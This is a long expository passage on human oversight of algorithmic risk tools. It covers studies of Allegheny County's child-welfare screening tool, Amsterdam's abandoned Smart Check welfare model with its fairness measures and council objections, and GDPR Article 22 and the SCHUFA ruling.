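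### When the screen showed the wrong score

For more than a year, a technical fault gave staff some wrong scores. The live system returned zeros for some of the records it looked up, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this fault to test whether staff followed the tool blindly. It compared the score on the screen with the score the model should have produced for 11,802 reports on which staff had a choice.

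Staff did take the tool into account. The county investigated about 45 percent of cases both before and after introducing it, but which cases it investigated changed. Among cases whose correct score called for a mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent.

Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low and about 30 percent of the rest. If they had followed the screen without thinking, the two rates would have been the same. Social workers then offered services in more than half of the investigated cases whose score was too low, and in 15 percent of the other investigated cases. So through the extra investigations, staff seem to have found families that the county thought needed help.

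Staff were less successful when the score was too high. They investigated 66 percent of all cases labelled mandatory, and still investigated 57 percent of those that should not have had the label. This error can lead to a family being investigated without good reason, and supervisors prevented only some of these investigations by overriding the label.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think two conditions helped. Staff could listen to the caller and look up the original records, which were often correct even when the tool's copy was wrong. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a 2022 study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. Closer agreement isn't necessarily worse, but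 an agency whose staff learned the job with the tool could have fewer people who notice a fault.

In a follow-up study, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) controlled for the month, the worker and the type of allegation, but warned that the fault did not affect cases at random. Among reports with the same correct score, staff were more likely to investigate those displayed with too low a score than those displayed correctly. The lower score can hardly have caused this, so the affected reports probably differed in other ways that worried staff. A mistaken mandatory label roughly doubled the odds of an investigation, although this estimate is imprecise. Fogliato and colleagues describe this result as a slight tendency towards automation bias.

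Even with these limits, the results are hard to explain if staff had no influence. But "correct" here means only what the model would have calculated from the right records. Someone could fix every such error without asking whether removal was the right outcome to predict.

### Racial disparities with and without the workers

Cheng and colleagues studied disagreement between staff and the tool that was not limited to faulty scores. They compared staff's decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 with a hypothetical policy in which the tool decided alone and the county investigated every child who scored at least 15, which the screen labelled high risk. The gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated would have been 20 percentage points under the tool alone, compared with 9 in the actual decisions.

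In April 2022 the county told the researchers about errors in the data, such as identification numbers that counted some children more than once, and sent them a new dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis*, repeated the calculations and got these results:

| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
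| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The main finding held, since staff's gap was 10.8 points smaller than the tool's would have been. But the comparison depends partly on the threshold. On the new data, the hypothetical policy would have sent about 59 percent of these children for investigation, while staff sent 47 percent. A much stricter policy of investigating only children with a mandatory label would still have produced a gap of 11.7 points.

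The first and last rows of the table are also very similar. Staff mostly kept the tool from widening the existing disparity but did little to reduce it. A smaller gap is not automatically fairer. If children in one group face more danger, equal rates could leave some of them without help, since an investigation can bring useful services as well as unwelcome intrusion.

The new data also reversed the comparison of accuracy between staff and the tool. In the first analysis, the tool alone would have been more accurate, at 51.0 percent compared with 46.5 percent for staff. In the second, staff were slightly more accurate, at 50.4 percent compared with 48.4 percent for the tool. A decision to investigate counted as accurate if a removal or a new report followed, and a decision not to investigate counted as accurate if neither did. But an investigation can lead to a removal, so the decision affects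 the outcome used to judge it. Stapleton and colleagues no longer claim that either staff or the tool is more accurate.

To understand the disagreements, the researchers observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors in July 2021. Staff considered the whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limits. A post by GroupLens (2022) describes a worker who checked parents' criminal and medical records only for evidence of drug abuse. In the worker's view, a prison term ten years earlier "has nothing to do with what's going on today". The interviews took place about three years after the decisions in the data, so this explanation is plausible but not proven.

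That worker didn't think the old prison term should count against the parent now, even though the record could be accurate and help to predict removal. This is a judgement about relevance, and perhaps fairness, rather than a correction to a calculation, so it is evidence against even the narrower claim that people in the loop can't act on an ethical objection. Such objections affected single cases, but across thousands of cases they may have reduced the racial gap.

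Allegheny's results may not hold elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues contrast them with an earlier study of bail hearings, in which judges who saw a risk score made more racially unequal decisions than the score's recommendations would have produced. In experiments, people asked to oversee an algorithm have also failed to correct its bias. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions to study how they treated such scores. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm relied too much on the past and lacked context, and they seldom changed their decisions to match it. They showed no sign of opposing such tools on principle.

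### What the screeners could not question

Screeners could reject a score but had little way to find out how the tool produced it. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed screeners at work. According to the county's summary of the study, staff did not know which data the tool used or how much weight each item had. One asked a researcher to explain the system, and some reran the tool with slightly different details to see what changed, a makeshift version of what Google's What-If Tool does for developers.

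Some screeners also felt pressure to follow the tool, or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreement required. They had to document their reasons for overriding a mandatory label, but not for accepting it. Screeners also felt that the county discounted their feedback about the tool. They kept their discretion, but these conditions made it harder to use and kept much of what they learned from reaching the people who could change the model.

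The outcome that the tool predicts was a deeper source of disagreement. Cheng and colleagues found that screeners' goals differed from the tool's target, so judging screeners by that target was like scoring them in "a game they are not actually playing". A screener has to decide whether someone should visit a child now, while the model estimates whether a court will remove the child within two years. Removal depends partly on how the county and the courts behave. Like the fraud records used to build a benefits model, past removals can carry officials' earlier biases into new scores.

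The county knows of this objection, since its *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) include "Doesn't the AFST just predict child welfare system decision-making?" But its public descriptions of what the tool predicts still vary. The *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* web page from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services says that the score estimates the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years", while another county page with the same title refers to future involvement in child welfare. These outcomes can differ because a child can suffer harm that no official discovers, and a court can remove a child who would have been safe at home. Anyone who wants to challenge the tool needs to know which outcome it was built to predict.

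The county can change both the target and the data, and it has dropped the model that predicted new reports and stopped using public assistance records. It says input from frontline staff has helped shape its policies on using the score. But a screener who disagrees with the target can only discount the score they are shown.

### What families and other critics said

Logan Stapleton and colleagues held seven discussion groups with 35 people, including parents, lawyers, social workers and administrators of non-profit agencies. The responses were mostly negative. Participants thought screening tools extended surveillance and reinforced an agency that punished families instead of supporting them. They feared the tools would perpetuate racism, and objected to the use of demographic details and postcodes. Some said the county should give the money spent on the tools to families, and that affected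 families should have more say in how agencies use the technology.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services replied that these concerns "did not appear justified". It pointed out that the researchers had not shown participants the evidence that such tools reduce racial gaps, and that some comments were about child welfare in general. That evidence is relevant to the accusation of bias, but not to objections about the tool's purpose or who controls it, such as those of a parent who wants the money spent differently or wants a say in the decision.

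*Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) cites research in which families and child welfare workers saw considerable benefits in certain proposed uses of prediction. A sample of 35 people can't show how common support or opposition is, but it can reveal objections that a study of screening rates would miss.

In their own 2023 analysis, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group argued that the tool's designers had built values into it. According to *Incident 502*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, the two groups found that the tool led to higher investigation rates for Black families and gave higher risk scores to households with disabled residents.

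The first finding resembles Cheng and colleagues' calculation for the tool alone, but staff's actual decisions were no more unequal after the tool was introduced than before. The finding on disability is harder to dismiss, because neither Cheng and colleagues nor De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether staff corrected for it. The tool's first version used records of public behavioural health services, so it probably had more data on parents who relied on those services than on parents who paid for private treatment. A screener who noticed this could give the score less weight in an individual case, but could not know how much the records had added to it.

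Other critics, including the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, worry that the county may one day automate the decisions to save money. County leaders say that the tool never decides alone. The current defaults are consistent with this, but they give the score more influence than it would have if it were only displayed on a screen.

### The county's defence

The county compares the tool with earlier screening practice. Staff make more than 80 screening decisions a day and could not read every record. When the county later used the tool to score old reports, it found that staff had investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. An independent ethical review found the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier practice.

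Its claim that the tool *reduces* racial disparities rests largely on later data. Rittenhouse and colleagues (2023) estimated that the gap in investigations of the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. The county calls this study independent, although two of its three authors, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, helped develop the tool. The estimate may still be right, but their involvement makes outside confirmation more important.

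The county also commissioned an evaluation from Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince at Stanford University, who compared decisions from before the tool with those made between October 2019 and March 2021. They estimated that the racial gap in investigations had shrunk by 32 percent, but this change was not statistically significant. Removals after an investigation also fell. The later period included the pandemic and other changes in county policy, so the tool's effect is hard to isolate.

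Fogliato and colleagues found no effect on disparities in the tool's first 17 months. The county has since revised both the model and the rules for using it, which may explain the difference. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment, found that giving workers access to a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations among low-risk children, which makes the county's claim more plausible. The tool may well have helped to narrow the gap in later years, but the estimates for Allegheny are too uncertain to show by how much.

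The tool was still in use in 2026. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an advocacy newsletter opposed to such systems, reports that a federal disability discrimination inquiry has been open since 2022 without public findings. It also describes a $6 million federal programme for states, territories and tribes to pilot similar predictions, with the first awards due around 30 September 2026. If its account of the inquiry is right, a forum with real authority has been examining the tool for years without giving families an answer.

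Allegheny County has been unusually open with researchers. It disclosed the fault in the scores, shared its data and let academics watch staff at work. De-Arteaga and colleagues praised it for this openness. Researchers can publish embarrassing results, but they can't order the county to change the model or reconsider a family's case. The county's planned improvements include telling screeners when their overrides help or harm performance, which would make screeners accountable for overriding the tool.

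A family may benefit from an override without knowing about it. When a screener disregards a parent's old prison sentence, the family may avoid an investigation, but the county hasn't had to justify using the sentence in the score. If someone reports the family again, a different screener may take the call and not override the score.

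## Amsterdam's Smart Check for welfare applications

Amsterdam's Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch) was a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. In Allegheny County, staff mostly kept their screening tool from widening a racial gap, whereas Amsterdam officials tried to remove such gaps from the model itself before they relied on it. They also consulted a council of welfare recipients and advocates, which advised them to stop. The city began designing the model in 2019, tried it on real applicants in 2023 and abandoned it that November.

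### Fewer investigations, better chosen

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to investigators if it looks suspicious. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon the applicant to city hall or visit the home unannounced, and the investigation may delay the payment. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city official's figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's initial selection of applications to investigate.

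The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and reject a higher share of those it did investigate. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the city's internal documents also listed avoiding bias against vulnerable groups and outperforming caseworkers as aims. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the purpose as keeping vulnerable people out of the debt that comes from having to repay excess welfare, rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible. The city projected in one document that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

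Officials had good reason to be careful. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or children of migrants. The government resigned over it in 2021. Amsterdam itself had once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted gender, parenthood and neighbourhood as risk factors. In 2022 the city wrote *The Fairness Handbook*, which the *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie TUe* (2026) lists among Dutch public bodies' efforts to prevent algorithmic bias.

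Smart Check could flag welfare applications but could not reject them. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in a public Dutch government database, three employees handled each flagged application in turn. One checked whether it deserved investigation, another investigated it and gave advice, and a third, from a different department, made the decision. Staff had instructions and training to guard against automation bias, and they could still refer applications that the model had not flagged. These checks covered individual applications, so the project team had to find out whether the model treated whole groups unfairly.

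### An explainable boosting machine

The city chose a kind of model called an explainable boosting machine. It belongs to the same family as the generalised additive models that data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' experiment read more accurately than SHAP charts. Each feature has its own curve, which gives the number of points that each value of the feature adds or subtracts. In its simplest form, the model adds up the points:

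*s* = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*₁₅(*x*₁₅)

Here *b* is a starting value, each *x* is one of the applicant's 15 features, and each *f* is the curve for that feature. The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) then turns the total into a risk score between 0 and 1.

The training procedure builds the curves from many small decision trees. Each new tree corrects part of the error left by the earlier trees, which is what "boosting" means. Because each tree uses only one feature, the software can add together all the trees for a feature, such as assets, and plot the result as a single curve. Some versions also include curves for pairs of features.

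Suppose, using invented amounts, that *b* is −0.4, an earlier period on welfare adds 0.5, having several registered addresses adds 0.3, and the other 13 features cancel out. The total is 0.4, which gives a risk score of 0.60. Smart Check sent applications above 0.56 for investigation, so it would flag this one. If the applicant had only one address and this added nothing, the score would be 0.52 and the application would proceed as normal. An employee could read the reason directly from the model, without needing a separate method such as LIME to approximate it.

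The 15 features included previous welfare applications, assets and the number of addresses on file. They did not include gender, nationality or age, and the designers tried to leave out proxies such as postcodes. These choices made the model easy to inspect, but a curve for assets doesn't show whether the people it penalises come mostly from one group. The city had to compare the model's results across groups to find that out.

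### Training on past suspicion

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate, so the data contained few applications that nobody had found suspicious. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", but caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of people.

The city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. Two officials could disagree, for example, about whether a missing bank statement was a mistake or a reason to investigate. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs a University of Amsterdam laboratory that the city consulted, warned that training on historical data would carry historical biases into the model.

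In May 2022 the city tested the model on applications from the previous year. Experts investigated the flagged applications again to see which flags were justified, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

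The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

### Four measures, two answers

Lighthouse Reports published four measures of how this first model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. They are easier to compare as numbers of people. Working back from the published percentages gives these approximate results for every 1,000 applicants in each group:

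| Result | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, investigation-worthy | 354 | 209 |
| Flagged, not investigation-worthy | 177 | 137 |
| Not flagged, investigation-worthy | 243 | 261 |
| Not flagged, not investigation-worthy | 226 | 393 |

Each measure divides some of these people by a different total:

| Measure | Calculation for the non-Dutch group | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | (354 + 177) / 1,000 | 53.04% | 34.58% |
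| False positive share | 177 / 1,000 | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 177 / (177 + 226) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 177 / (354 + 177) | 33.33% | 39.60% |

By the first three measures, the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse. It flagged a larger share of them, and wrongly flagged a larger share. The false positive rate shows the largest difference in wrongful flags because it counts only people whose applications did not deserve investigation. Of these people, the model flagged 44 percent of the non-Dutch and 26 percent of the Dutch. But Dutch applicants fared worse by the false discovery rate, because 40 percent of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33 percent of those on non-Dutch applicants.

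The groups' *base rates* explain much of this. About 59.7 percent of non-Dutch applicants in these results counted as investigation-worthy, compared with 47 percent of Dutch applicants. A flag on a non-Dutch applicant was therefore more likely to be right, even though the model wrongly flagged a larger share of the non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong. Both base rates are far above the 7 percent that caseworkers normally flagged, so they can't describe welfare applicants in general.

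If *p* is a group's base rate, FPR its false positive rate and TPR the share of its investigation-worthy applications that the model flags, then:

false discovery rate = FPR × (1 − *p*) / [FPR × (1 − *p*) + TPR × *p*]

Suppose a new model had an FPR of 30 percent and a TPR of 50 percent in both groups. An applicant's chance of being flagged would then depend on the application's true status, not on citizenship. The false discovery rate would still be about 29 percent for non-Dutch people and 40 percent for Dutch people, because *p* differs between the groups. An imperfect model can't make all three measures equal across groups with different base rates.

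Lighthouse Reports overstates the trade-off when it compares this to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. A more accurate model could shrink several of the gaps at once, and one that made no mistakes would have no false positives in any group. But in Amsterdam the non-Dutch group had the higher false positive rate and the lower false discovery rate, so removing wrongful flags from that group would narrow the first gap and widen the second.

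The comparison also depends on the accuracy of the labels. Suppose that all the Dutch labels were right, but that officials had been too quick to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, and 35 of the 354 flags counted as correct for that group, about a tenth, were mistakes. The false discovery rate for non-Dutch applicants would then rise to about 40 percent, slightly above the Dutch figure, and they would fare worse by every measure in the table.

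### The city's choice and the correction

The city chose to equalise the false positive share because officials wanted to spread the harm of groundless investigations evenly across groups. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it focused too narrowly on the efficiency of the predictions and not on the effect on vulnerable groups.

This is a sensible reason to count wrongful investigations, but it supports using the false positive rate equally well, and the two measures can give different results. Suppose the city had removed 40 of the 177 wrongful flags per 1,000 people in the non-Dutch group and changed nothing else. Both groups would then have had 137 wrongful flags per 1,000 people, and the model would have passed the city's test. But among people whose applications were in order, 34 percent of the non-Dutch group would still have been flagged, compared with 26 percent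 of the Dutch group. The city's measure would not show this gap because it divides by everyone in the group, including people with real errors in their applications, and the non-Dutch group had more such people.

To correct the model, the team reweighted the training data. Among applicants who had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western nationality. It did the opposite among applicants who had not deserved investigation. The false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were then almost equal.

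The team corrected only for nationality, so men remained more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports also found that the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and the difference increased after the reweighting. The city later said its own bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children. The analysis therefore could not have shown that the correction made things worse for parents.

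Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, wrote to officials that equal treatment of migrants as a whole would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain postcodes. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, took the reweighted results as permission to go ahead: "Because it was fair … we could continue the process." The team had known that the city would cancel the project if the bias remained.

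### The pilot

Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August 2023, though the city says on its own pages that it started in April. The model scored all incoming applications, almost 1,600 in total, and a flag could now have consequences for the applicant.

The bias reversed, with women 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The city had found the same pattern among its caseworkers. Investigations increased, although the main purpose had been to reduce them, and the chance that an investigation would find something hardly changed.

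Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the cases in the training data deserved investigation, so the model learned to give high scores. If exactly half of the training cases and 7 percent of real applications deserved investigation, and the two sets were otherwise alike, an application with a score of 0.56 would have only about a 9 percent probability of deserving investigation. The city could have reduced the number of investigations by raising the threshold.

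The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be due to chance. If the pilot had scored 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 100 men and 122 women, the difference would be 22 percent, but random variation alone would produce one at least that large about one time in nine. The real numbers may have been larger or smaller. A pilot of this size can reveal a very large bias but can't reliably measure a moderate one in each of several groups.

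This may be why the city described the results differently. A case study on Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, reports that the bias analysis was inconclusive but that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. These performance claims are hard to reconcile with Lighthouse Reports' findings. If investigations increased and the share that found something barely changed, more people must have faced groundless investigations. The city and Lighthouse Reports may have counted different things, since an employee could dismiss a flag before any investigation began.

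The pilot also did not offer a clean comparison with the old method. The Pulitzer Center's article describes a person reviewing the same applications alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old selection, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city had to judge the model against caseworkers' results from another period, when the applicants may have been different.

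### Tests that the city ran itself

Most of these figures come from tests that city officials ran for journalists at Lighthouse Reports. Amsterdam gave the journalists the model, its code and its documentation after a public records request in 2023, but European data protection law prevented the city from sharing records of individual applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the journalists therefore wrote the tests and sent them to the officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals.

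The totals covered eight ways of dividing applicants, including gender, citizenship, parenthood and three age limits. For each, the city supplied results from the training, first-test and pilot data, with and without the reweighting. The journalists could therefore calculate measures that the city had not chosen, and doing so revealed the problem with parents. However, separate totals for women and for non-Dutch people can't show how the model treated non-Dutch women, so they can't settle de Zwart's objection.

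The journalists had to trust the city's numbers. They saw no sign of tampering, and the results largely agreed with internal reports that the city had not written for publication. They were more worried that the city couldn't fully reproduce its own work. It failed to recreate its original split of the data into training and test sets. Its new figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain, though the overall findings were the same.

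Because of these problems, the percentages may not be accurate to the decimal places given. The problems matter less for the main findings, several of which embarrassed the city that supplied the data. An outside group could not have run such tests on most public systems, and Lighthouse Reports suggests that others could copy the arrangement. But it depended on the city's cooperation, and the journalists could not make Amsterdam answer.

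### The Participation Council

The people whom Smart Check would score had a formal body to represent them. The Gemeente Amsterdam's municipal ordinance *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015) set up a Participation Council of up to 15 members. At least a third of the seats were for welfare clients, and the rest were for organisations that represented them.

The Council could question far more than a claimant could by appealing against a refusal. It could advise on the preparation, execution, monitoring and evaluation of welfare policy, with or without being asked. The head of the department had to give it adequate and timely information and meet it every two months. The city's executive had to explicitly consider its advice when making decisions. The Council could not advise on individual cases, which clients could pursue through the usual complaints and appeals. It had no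 veto, and the executive would disregard late advice. The deadline was normally four weeks, and at most eight.

City employees presented Smart Check to the Council in the autumn of 2021. They explained the model's purpose, data and bias analysis and how it would change staff's work, then answered questions. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member who had helped found a group for women on welfare in the 1970s, recalled that members wanted to know, "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" The members were still not persuaded after two more meetings.

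In March 2022 the Council advised the city to stop. It gave three main reasons:

- Treating age as a sign of possible fraud was discriminatory, and so were some of the other variables.
- Only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate.
- The city was using algorithms on its residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

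In response to the objection to particular variables, the city removed age and others that might introduce bias, and reduced the number of variables overall. According to the case study on Openresearch.amsterdam, it also took more care to demonstrate that it was using personal data responsibly. This only partly addressed the privacy complaint, because the Council had objected to any processing of the data for this purpose. The city continued with the project, and the Council stopped taking part in its development.

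The Council's advice identified a real risk about two months before the city's first test found bias against migrants. The Council never claimed that caseworkers were fair. When reporters asked van der Vliet about discrimination in the existing process, she replied that the Council had always said it existed.

De Koning thought the Council would never have approved, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. Surveys suggest that people outside the Council share its distrust. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025) describes a study of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose between a human decision after a longer wait, such as eight weeks, and a faster AI decision with a higher risk of wrongful rejection. Benefit recipients rejected the AI more often than non-recipients, who overestimated how much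 recipients would trust it, even when they could earn money for guessing accurately. The option to appeal to a human official made little difference.

These surveys concerned decisions about benefits themselves, whereas Smart Check only selected applications for investigation. Still, they suggest that officials who don't receive welfare may easily misjudge what recipients will accept, which is a reason to have a body such as the Council and to take its refusal seriously.

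### Who stopped Smart Check

Despite the Council's objection, the city continued the project for another 20 months, built a corrected model and used it on real applicants. Other bodies it consulted, including its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte, had approved the project.

Amsterdam's elected city council had more authority, but officials did not tell its members about the pilot until March 2023, the month they planned to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt the city was informing the council rather than asking it to decide.

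In early November 2023, after the pilot, de Zwart recommended that the city end the project. He argued that it risked automating unequal treatment and that nobody had shown it to be useful enough to justify the risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop the project. He had required the city to rule out unintended discrimination with certainty, and the pilot had not achieved this. He later said that he would have found a biased algorithm very hard to justify and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. Council members endorsed his decision in April 2024.

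The pilot results were therefore the immediate cause. De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, and they might well have got them if the results had been better, despite the Council's advice. The Council changed what went into the model and raised the objections that politicians later took up. Openresearch.amsterdam calls its role in the development phase "crucial", which is fair with regard to the variables. But the city could consider the Council's advice on whether Smart Check should exist and still proceed against it.

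In Bovens's terms, this was mostly participation. The Council gave its opinion in advance, and the executive owed it information and consideration but faced no consequences for continuing. Groot Wassink did expect consequences from the elected council, which could hold him responsible in public, and this expectation seems to have influenced him. Applicants had a weaker position than either body, and one who went through a groundless investigation and then received the full payment had no refusal to appeal.

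The Participation Council no longer existed when the elected council endorsed the end of Smart Check. The city had repealed the Participation Council's ordinance in January 2024. The Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) attributes the repeal to an evaluation that found the participation system was not working properly. It doesn't mention Smart Check, and the timing does not prove a connection. For a year the city consulted client organisations without an ordinance.

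The Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) replaces the Participation Council with an advisory council of six to 12 members. The city must give the new council more practical support, including helping it write its advice and explaining policy questions. Former members of the Participation Council can't join, which the city says is to give others a turn. The rule also prevents anyone who questioned Smart Check as a member from bringing that experience to the new council. As before, the executive must consider the council's advice but can decide against it.

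### The city's own view

Officials disagreed about what they had learned. De Koning considered the project properly scientific because the city set out to see whether the model would work and was prepared to stop. This view has some merit. Amsterdam tested for bias before the launch, published an entry in the register, opened its code to critics and withdrew the model within months. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

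Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who had worked on the project, thought in 2025 that the city had perhaps been wrong to start with one of the most complicated systems. He ruled out using AI to assess welfare applications again. A city spokesperson partly blamed the wider problem on the national welfare system, which "creates distrust and obliges municipalities to punish".

The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. IJmker recalled a conversation with a colleague about hiring more people for personal contact with residents instead. She also thought the many protocols had obscured political questions, such as what kind of profiling the city considered justified. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied for it.

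Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project who has since left the city, regretted instead that the work went back to caseworkers whose own biases the city had measured but not corrected. In his view, going back to them was also a decision, though the city did not treat it as one. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

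## European law on human intervention and oversight

Amsterdam put three employees between a Smart Check flag and the decision on an application. Under European law, an applicant's rights can depend on whether such people are involved. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, protects people against certain decisions that a computer makes alone. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the makers and users of some AI systems to equip people to oversee those systems.

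### The word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may make such a decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and includes safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15, the person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

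Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It applies, for example, if a bank's software refuses every applicant with a score below 600 and sends the letters itself. But the bank might hire a clerk who clicks "confirm" on 300 refusals in an eight-hour day, or one every 96 seconds. The bank can then argue that a person makes the decisions, so applicants no longer have a right to human intervention, even though every applicant gets the same result as before.

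European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines they revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, human involvement has to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The clerk's review wouldn't meet that standard. But the guidelines don't bind courts, and an applicant has no easy way to find out how long the clerk spent on her file.

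Baum and Laux observe that lawyers widely read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a human in the loop. Under that reading, an organisation gets credit for adding a human review step, whether or not the reviewer can supervise the system.

The European Commission has proposed loosening the article. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the proposal would abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. National governments seem to have had doubts too. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, a draft compromise in the Council appeared to drop the change as of March 2026, though the draft could still be revised.

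### SCHUFA and scores that others rely on

One company can also calculate a score and leave the decision to another. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to disclose the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to court.

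Article 22 has three conditions, and the CJEU found that SCHUFA's scoring met all of them:

- There must be a *decision*. The CJEU read the word broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
- It must rest *solely on automated processing*. SCHUFA's software produced the score by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.
- It must have a *legal or similarly significant effect*. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

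Calculating a score is therefore itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract. This applies even if a bank employee signs the refusal, because the CJEU looked at how the score came about rather than who signed.

The CJEU was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation of its logic, and the bank couldn't give one because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The judgment puts the duty on the company that has the information. It also treats Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, so a regulator doesn't have to wait for a complaint. SCHUFA therefore needed an exception, and the only candidate was a German law on scoring. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether that law qualified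 as an exception, which the German court had already seriously doubted.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, points out that the argument depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. The CJEU did not specify how often a bank must follow the score, and a high rate of agreement is weak evidence by itself. If a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with poor scores, its staff may be following the score, or they may be reading each file and reaching the same conclusion. Testing this would require showing staff some files with no score or a wrong one. A technical fault did this in Allegheny County, and staff there often noticed, so a European court might well find that such a tool did not play the determining role that SCHUFA's score did.

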